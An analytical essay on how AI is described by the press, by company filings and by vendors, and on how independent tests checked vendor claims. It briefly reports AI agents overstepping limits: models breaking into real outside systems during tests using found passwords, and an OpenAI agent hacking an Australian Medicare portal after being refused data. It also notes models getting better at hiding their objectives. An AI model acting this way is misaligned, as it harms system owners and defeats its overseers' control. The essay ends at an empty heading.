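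The share was much higher in *The New York Times* in early 2024. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the newspaper's AI coverage from January to March worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Barakat also says the newspaper tended to call industry insiders "experts" and to present outside critics as sceptics. She doesn't give the number of articles or say how she checked the coding, so the figure is rough. Stories about what companies are doing also naturally quote many people from industry.

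Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) describes an analysis of 12,000 articles from 2025, published by 500 outlets in 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators. Coverage was positive 57% of the time, and optimism rose around model launches, conferences and investment announcements, then faded. If that is right, the tone of the news depends partly on when vendors schedule these events. However, Carma sells media monitoring to companies, so it has an interest in showing that coverage matters.

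These studies counted different things in different countries, so their figures do not show a trend. In all of them, industry was the largest or nearly the largest group of outside sources.

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) describes coverage that often echoes product announcements, especially in specialist technology outlets. It links this to reporters' lack of time and to the ready-made material that public relations agencies supply. An earlier analysis that it cites found that five Brazilian technology sites published an average of 50 articles a day each, a pace that would make it impractical to test every product they covered. The journalism professor Marisa Porto, in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, says that outlets also rarely go back later to see whether a product worked as described. That is her impression, and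 it would be useful to measure how often they do.

### Whether sources shape the story

Heavy use of industry sources matters little unless it changes what journalists write. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles, and their agreement was generally above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

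One study separated sources with a stake in the AI product, including university researchers who had built it, from all other sources. Of the articles that cited only sources with a stake, 71% stressed benefits. The share was 46% for articles that cited both kinds of source and 12% for articles that cited nobody with a stake.

This pattern does not prove that the sources caused the tone. A journalist writing about a launch will call the company, and one writing about a biased algorithm will call its critics, so the subject of the article could explain both the choice of sources and the tone. About a fifth of the articles that cited only people with a stake still stressed downsides, mostly because the journalists voiced their own doubts. The share was 38% at *The New York Times* and 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*.

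Outright hype was rare in all three papers. It usually took up a sentence or two and came from industry figures developing the product. Disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises was more common.

### Is the coverage too favourable?

Critics of the press tend to assume that its coverage of AI is favorable. Nielsen cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, which found largely positive evaluations of AI. Some newer work has found more criticism. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that coverage in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023 was more critical than scholars had assumed. According to *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, American legacy media have moved beyond their early optimism.

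Findings about press coverage depend partly on the method used. Zai and colleagues coded their articles by hand and also analysed them with software that groups words into topics and scores their sentiment. On AI's usefulness in everyday life and on its economic effects, the human coders found mostly favourable arguments, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The software also put politicians at 33% of the voices, ten times the share found by hand, because it counted people named in an article even if they made no argument.

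How negative AI coverage seems also depends on what it is compared with. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used two language models to analyze 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative.

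The models also wrote down the moral of each story. North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for general negativity. Agreement between the two models on the most common moral keywords was low or moderate.

Tone is a poor guide to accuracy. More than half of the articles in the year that Vicsek and colleagues studied mentioned AI's shortcomings. Some told readers to expect small, gradual improvements, but OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after that year ended.

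## What companies disclose to investors, users and governments

Few AI advertisements mention risk, but securities law lets investors penalize companies for omitting risks from their disclosures. Users have much less power to do this, and a government may have to rely on a vendor to report problems voluntarily. If companies disclose only what the law requires, these three audiences should receive quite different information.

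### Annual reports

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must file an annual report, called a 10-K, that lists their most significant risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can punish a company for a false or incomplete filing, and shareholders can sue. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". In filings for 2020, 4% of companies mentioned AI among their risks. For 2024, 43% did, about seven times the share for 2022.

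Many of these companies don't sell AI. In the 2024 filings, 26% listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in the section that describes their business, while only 7% did the reverse.

The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies: the ten largest US technology firms, twenty chosen at random, and twenty that had recently begun to mention AI as a risk. Legal trouble came up most, with an average of 11 sentences per filing, followed by competition with 8. Harm to society, such as fraud, bias or loss of privacy, averaged 5. None of the companies mentioned job losses caused by AI, its environmental costs or its dangerous capabilities.

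The large technology firms, several of which sell AI, tended to attribute harm to misuse by others and rarely acknowledged their own part in it. Companies outside the technology industry were more likely to mention that AI can be biased, opaque or unreliable. This fits their incentives, because an airline, for example, loses little by admitting that its supplier's product has faults. However, the sample included only ten technology firms.

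Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also judged much of the wording vague. Meta, for example, told investors there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". They acknowledge, however, that they did not measure vagueness systematically.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, tried to measure how specific companies' disclosures about AI are in Britain. They collected 9,821 annual reports published by 1,362 listed companies between 2020 and early 2026, and used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort the passages about AI and grade how specific they were. A warning that AI "may impact our business" would get the lowest grade. A warning that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance obligations would get the middle grade, because it names a problem but not how it would arise or what the company is doing about it. To get the top grade, a company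 had to give such details, for example by saying that it had set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with EU law by a given date.

The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, much as in the United States. Of the 643 reports that warned about AI in 2025, only 67 gave details and got the top grade, or 4.3% of all reports that year. Most of the rest named a specific problem without giving details, and about one in nine offered only boilerplate. Since 2023, about a tenth of the reports that warned about AI have given details, so companies are warning more often but not more informatively.

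These grades are approximate. One person labelled the passages on which Jaworski and Sutton tested the model, then reviewed every disagreement after seeing the model's answers, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. Deciding whether a passage names a problem or explains it also takes judgement. But the gap is nearly tenfold, so it would probably remain even if many of the grades were wrong.

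Companies almost never describe harm that AI has already caused in their annual reports. The model found nine passages in the 9,821 reports that seemed to describe a real incident, but when Jaworski and Sutton read them, only five did, in four reports. British law requires companies to describe their principal risks, which may not include a small incident that is over. Companies may also stay vague on purpose, since a specific admission could help someone sue them or frighten investors.

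### Anthropic's prospectus

Neither study looked closely at a company whose main business is selling large AI models. Anthropic became a good test case when it published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. The SEC had been reviewing it confidentially since Anthropic submitted a draft on 1 June.

Anthropic's risk factors are more unusual for their content than for their length. Mills compared their 69,800 words with Meta's 15,600, but Meta went public in 2012, and the same chart gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a great many risks.

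Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that researchers, officials and people inside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to use appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It said this applies particularly if people misuse the systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The statement gives no probability, but Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

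Readers disagreed about how candid the filing was. Mills called it "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Mills seems to have compared the prospectus with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere, so both judgements can be right.

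In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how lawyers might word extinction as a risk factor. The State of AI, a small news site, expected Anthropic to recast catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. That forecast was half right. Anthropic did describe the danger bluntly, but in a list of things that could harm its "reputation and brand, business, financial condition".

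Some other warnings are much more specific than is typical of annual reports. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills, one model used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

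Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. According to ABC News, it conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Nolan reports that it also warned that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

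All of these warnings describe things that have already happened. A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on this theory, because Alphabet had discovered a privacy failure in its Google+ social network and left it out of its filings.

A long list of warnings also protects the issuer from lawsuits over the dangers it describes. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statute that shields companies' forecasts, so a company going public relies on court decisions, which protect a forecast only when specific warnings accompany it. Lawyers therefore have reason to describe each danger separately.

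Being candid with investors can still hurt a company in court. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic lists its own public statements about AI risk as a hazard because they "may be used against us in litigation". Someone harmed by Claude could cite them as evidence that the company knew of the danger. A vendor that isn't selling shares has the same reason to stay quiet, but no securities lawyer advising it to disclose the risks.

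Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects more broadly that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. Job losses, for instance, appear as a possible cost to the company. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions that workers may lose their skills. His evidence comes from a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled himself, and he would like Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement".

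He is criticizing the law more than the company. The risk factors in a prospectus exist to warn investors about losing money, so they need to cover harm to other people only if it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If a chatbot's mistakes cost 10,000 people $500 each and none of them could prove it, the public would lose $5 million. The prospectus could leave this out because shareholders would lose nothing.

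As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that these disclosures describe effort rather than results.

### What vendors tell users

Most chatbot users are more likely to see the vendor's website and the chatbot's own answers than a prospectus. Michael Moreno and Susan Aaronson examined both for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, according to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025). Only Google and OpenAI mentioned "responsible AI" or anything similar on their websites. None of the four companies explained there how such principles shape their chatbots, or who is accountable if a chatbot harms someone.

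Moreno and Aaronson also counted words in the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and found that terms for responsible AI made up one word in 25,000. This is weak evidence about the companies' conduct, because a document can report how often a model helps with dangerous requests without using any of those terms. They also asked the chatbots about fairness and democratic values, got vague answers, and suggested that the companies had not trained the chatbots on these principles. This is weak evidence too, because a chatbot's account of its own training is unreliable. The missing statement about accountability is a sounder finding, since a reader can check whether a website has one.

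### Medical disclaimers

A chatbot can also warn people when they ask for advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models from five vendors, three times each. They looked for explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model they tested, 12.4% from models released in 2023, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

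The 2025 figure is reliable, since the four models from that year scored 0%, 0%, 2.1% and 1.8%, an average of just under 1%. The 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety, so its average depends heavily on the mix of questions.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of AI responses to medical images that carried a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit their other numbers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a disclaimer with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. Averaging it with the other three 2025 models gives about 10%, so the published figure seems to leave it out. With it included, the rate fell by about half, and most of the remaining disclaimers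 came from Google.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) measured such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave four models 227 questions that patients had asked online about undiagnosed symptoms. In July 2025, 97% of the 908 answers told the patient to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Grok 3 included no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test, but 89% of its answers in Reis and colleagues' test referred the patient to a professional explicitly or urgently.

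In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of warning separately in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models by eight developers. Overall, 85% of answers recommended a professional, and 11% stated that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. In 21 of the models, fewer than 2% of answers included the second warning. The table gives the rates for each developer's newest audited model on questions worded as a patient would write them.

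| Developer and model | Advises seeing a professional | States that it is not a doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Mistral, Medium 3.5 | 76% | 1% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 95% | 1% |

The explicit disclaimer is rare in answers from the newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but Grok now includes it more often than in 2025. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across vendors or generations. The counts come from an OpenAI model, which detected advice to see a professional in more answers than human coders did (85% against 74%). The human coders also often disagreed about what counted as such advice, so the figures in the middle column are less certain than they look.

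Vendors may have replaced the warning that a chatbot isn't a doctor with advice to see one because the advice is probably more useful. But it does not tell users that the chatbot's answer could be wrong. Vendors also had a commercial reason to drop the disclaimer, which interrupts the conversation and makes the product sound less expert. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why it disappeared, because developers don't publish the relevant design decisions. They did find that the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers for images, which would fit with vendors dropping the warning when they thought users needed it less.

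These tests sent questions to the models through programming interfaces. The chat websites that most people use often display a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, which these counts don't include.

Warnings are much rarer in some other AI products. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined the AI summaries that Google places above its search results for questions about baby care and pregnancy. About 89% had no warning of any kind, not even advice to see a doctor. In the mental health audit, Gemini gave that advice in more than nine in ten answers to patients. Many questions about babies are harmless, which explains some of the difference. Of the older web page excerpts that Google also shows, 93% had no warning, so the short format may matter more than the AI.

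Chatbots also give fewer warnings when users upload pictures. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test of chatbots on questions about back pain, reports disclaimers in 83% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers to questions with images. The researchers must have used a broad definition of a disclaimer to reach 83%, but the gap is large under any definition. Patients would struggle to check a chatbot's reading of their own scan, so vendors are more often leaving out warnings where users most need them.

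The missing disclaimers may have changed users' behaviour less than the counts suggest. *But it sounded confident* found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second opinion.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

When an AI system does harm outside the company that built it, that company may be the only one that knows. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported this, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text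 messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it found the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the delay, though the government added to it.

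The email was fairly informative. OpenAI described how its model had got in, reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, and offered a briefing. The company later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the complaint Anthony Albanese made on 24 September.

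Nobody in the Australian government appears to have known about the breach before OpenAI's email, so the company told officials without pressure from them. The public learned of it from the government, not from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). In messages that Information Age describes, officials worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready, so both sides were thinking about the publicity.

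By 16 October, about three weeks after the news broke, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company started looking for such cases only after the July incident, though before Australia complained. Outside events probably prompted the search and may have hastened publication, but they do not explain why the company missed the cases when they happened.

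Anthropic published earlier, disclosing between 30 July and 9 September four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it called the models' behaviour reckless. The last of these disclosures came two weeks before Australia's announcement, so the Australian row cannot have prompted them. But they did not include a further case that British government testers had reported. Anthropic was also preparing a prospectus, and the SEC was already reviewing a draft. Leaving the incidents out would have exposed the company to lawsuits from its new shareholders, so it had a legal reason to disclose them, though it may also have acted out of conviction.

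### How far disclosure follows legal duty

The best evidence that legal duties affect what companies disclose about AI comes from London's two main stock markets. Companies on the Main Market must follow listing rules and a governance code that covers how boards assess risk. Companies on AIM, a market for smaller companies, must still describe their principal risks but are exempt from most of the other requirements. Jaworski and Sutton found that in 2025, 57.8% of Main Market reports mentioned AI as a risk, compared with 6.4% of AIM reports.

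AIM companies also write less about AI, but that explains only part of the gap. Among reports that mentioned AI, about three-quarters on the Main Market listed it as a risk, compared with about one in six on AIM. Smaller companies have fewer lawyers and staff to write reports, so AIM's lighter rules may not explain all of the remaining difference.

In the United States, companies already had to disclose their significant risks in 2020, but almost none mentioned AI. The share that did later rose tenfold under the same requirement. ChatGPT was released during that period, and SEC officials repeatedly warned companies about AI washing and vague statements about AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that companies similarly under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators stepped in. Companies then wrote more about cybersecurity, but researchers still disagree about whether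 their disclosures became more useful.

Vendors also disclose things that no law requires. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) points out that general-purpose chatbots do not face the pre-release review that medical products do, so their health warnings are largely self-imposed. A California law signed in October 2025 forbids vendors from implying that a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed professional, but it does not require a warning with every answer. Almost every chatbot sends patients to a doctor, which also protects the vendor if the advice is bad. Whether the chatbot says that it is not a doctor depends on the vendor and the model.

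Australia's government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, and the Medicare case gives some idea of what a reporting deadline would achieve. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, OpenAI would have had to tell Services Australia by about 15 August, about 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done.

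## Vendor claims checked by independent tests

A vendor's disclosures cover only what it knows and chooses to report. Outsiders can check many claims without relying on those disclosures by running the product on their own cases and comparing the results with what the vendor promised. Such tests have shown that some claims were exaggerated and others were true.

External validation guards against two problems. Developers who test a product repeatedly on the same data tend to adjust it until it does well there, often unintentionally. The test data can also share quirks with the data the product learned from. Suppose the nurses at one hospital take a patient's temperature more often when they are worried. A program trained on that hospital's records may learn to treat frequent readings as a warning sign, which will fail at a hospital where a machine takes everyone's temperature every hour.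 According to *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection, models that look accurate in research often do worse elsewhere because patients, medical practice and data quality differ between hospitals.

### Legal research tools

A lawyer who cites a ruling that no court issued can face sanctions, so suppliers of legal software had a strong reason to promise that their AI would not invent cases. In 2023 Casetext described its method as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said its method avoided them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. The method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of real legal documents and gives the results to a language model, which writes the answer. The model does not rely on memory alone, but the search can return a ruling that a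 higher court has overturned, and the model can misread a ruling that still stands.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested three of these tools, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters. They preregistered the study, fixing its design before they saw any results. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, counting any answer that got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4, a leading general-purpose model at the time, hallucinated more often, so retrieval did help, but less than the vendors had said.

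LexisNexis could defend its wording because it had guaranteed only the citations, not the answers. A tool can link to a real case and still misstate what the judge decided. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" will probably expect more than a working link, and the company's marketing relied on that expectation.

The Stanford team made some of its questions deliberately difficult, including some that rested on a false premise, so lawyers doing routine work may have seen fewer errors. Thomson Reuters at first refused access to its Westlaw research tool, so the researchers tested a different one, and the company then complained that they had chosen the wrong product. When the researchers were given access to the Westlaw tool and tested it, it had the highest error rate of the three.

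These figures describe products from spring 2024. Both companies have since released assistants built on stronger models, so the 2024 rates may not apply to the newer products.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to many American hospitals. One of its add-ons scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and alerts staff when the score is high. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

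Researchers usually summarize such a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured 0.63. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk score about 63 times in 100, compared with 76 to 83 times based on Epic's figures. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model to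 their own patients before they use it.

The contrast between 0.83 and 0.63 became a standard example of AI overclaiming, but 0.63 is only one of several outside measurements. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Some disagreements of this kind come from differences in method. Researchers can judge each patient once, by their highest score, or judge every score the model issued, and the two approaches can give different answers. Still, a hospital that bought the model based on Epic's figures could not have known where in that range its own results would fall.

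In November 2022, Epic released a second version that learns from each hospital's own records instead of using the same fixed weights everywhere. This addresses the weakness that outside tests had exposed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The earlier figure of 0.63 applies only to the first version.

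The new version still produces many false alarms, which the AUC doesn't show. If 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, a good model might catch 40 of them (80%) and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950 (20%). Staff would then get 230 alerts, and only about one in six would be right. The researchers recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients and find ways to silence some alerts.

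### Leaderboards as advertising

Most buyers never see a study like these. They see a benchmark score or a ranking, usually one that the vendor picked.

Chatbot Arena became one of the most quoted rankings of language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one for chess players. On that scale, a model with a lead of 100 points should win a share of votes equal to

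1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400))

or about 64%. Meta used the ranking when it launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, advertising a score that put it near the top. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, as small print in the announcement said. The version that customers could download later placed 32nd.

That month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues described a wider problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Chatbot Arena had let a small group of vendors test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta, Google and Amazon did this most in the period studied, and Meta tested 27 variants before launching Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Singh's team also entered its own models in the real Arena and found that a vendor could get a higher score even by submitting identical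 copies of one model.

The gain comes from choosing which result to report after seeing them all. Someone who rolls a die ten times and reports only the highest roll will report about 5.8 on average, though the die averages 3.5. The formula behind the Arena's scores assumes that nobody has picked among results in this way.

Chatbot Arena's operators replied that they had published their policy on pre-release testing in 2024. They also said the simulation ignored real differences between variants, and they rejected the idea that the best variant was merely lucky.

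If the scores of ten variants follow a bell curve, the best one will on average beat the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations. A gain of 100 points therefore requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. For a model with 3,000 votes, chance variation in the votes produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so testing ten identical copies would yield a gain of roughly 10 points. To get anywhere near 100, a vendor needs variants that voters like to different degrees.

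So the operators were partly right, because a large gain mostly reflects a model that voters like more. But a vendor with ten private attempts still has an advantage over a vendor with one. And the score misleads customers outright if, as with Llama 4, the vendor releases a different model from the one that earned it. Singh's team also had a stake in the result, since several of its members worked for Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking.

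Advertising with these scores continued after the criticism. In October 2026 the site menu on Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) promoted an image generator for its "best-in-class Arena ELO scores at a lower price". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper by sceptics, argues that such votes measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well it performs in long tasks with real consequences. This describes the vote fairly, but the top-ranked models may still be good at long tasks, since the vote doesn't test for that.

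Vendors quote more demanding benchmarks too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, at roughly 40 minutes a task. OpenAI chose its own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison, which scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. A manager who wants the software to update customer records would also need to know what happened in the other 27% of tasks, since a program that stops and asks for help causes much less trouble than one that saves the wrong address.

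### Benchmark scores and office work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmark scores with performance on the kind of work employers pay for. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

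OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for a first attempt, and they had trouble telling which findings mattered.

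The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a concern for any test that uses a model as the judge, which vendors and academics both do because it is cheap.

Epoch's test covers one small organization with high standards and an unusual line of work, so it is weak evidence of how the same models would do in an insurance office. Its method is more useful. Any employer can give a model jobs its staff have already finished, then have the staff mark the results without knowing whether a person or the model produced them.

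### Claims that came true

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marked a problem as open when he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post. Finding the solutions was still useful, because the literature is scattered and hard to search.

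A year later, OpenAI's models were proving theorems nobody had proved before. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 18 October 2026 the models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That month OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles, again with a proof in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

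A Lean proof is easier to verify than most AI claims, and it takes very little trust in the vendor to do so. Anyone can run the checker, and a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

But a proof checker can't establish who had the ideas. In September, OpenAI also published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The theorem is proved either way, but outsiders depend on the vendor's records to judge how much the machine discovered on its own.

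Microsoft's claim about its medical system also held up, though less clearly. In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. MAI-DxO has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, The Stack noted that the test used 304 cases and 21 American and British doctors, and asked whether the system could diagnose rare diseases but not recognize common ones.

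Microsoft's paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. It included horses.

| Cases | Microsoft's system | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard journal cases, 2025 announcement | Up to 85% | About 20%, without reference materials |
| Very hard journal cases, 2026 paper | 83% | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them |
| More typical emergency cases, 2026 paper | 80% | 47% |

The system's score barely changed between the announcement and the paper, but the physicians' score rose because in 2026 Microsoft also let them consult textbooks and search the internet, as doctors do. That cut the system's advantage on the hard cases from more than fourfold to 2.3-fold. On typical cases, its advantage was 1.7-fold. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) said "more than twice as accurate", while a Korean report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS,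 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), gave a figure of 3.7 in its subheading, taken from the comparison in which the doctors had no references.

The doctors in the study were generalists, whereas hospitals usually send such hard cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the cases were simulations, so the study did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report, attributes much of the improvement to the models that MAI-DxO runs on. The best results used OpenAI's models, so OpenAI shares the credit with Microsoft.

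Microsoft's 85% was close to the 83% in *Science*, so readers who discounted it because of Epic or the legal tools would have been misled. Weil's mistake likewise gave little indication of what OpenAI's models would do twelve months later. The weak part of Microsoft's announcement was its comparison with doctors, which a reader could have spotted in 2025 by asking what the doctors had been allowed to use.

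### Reassurance under audit

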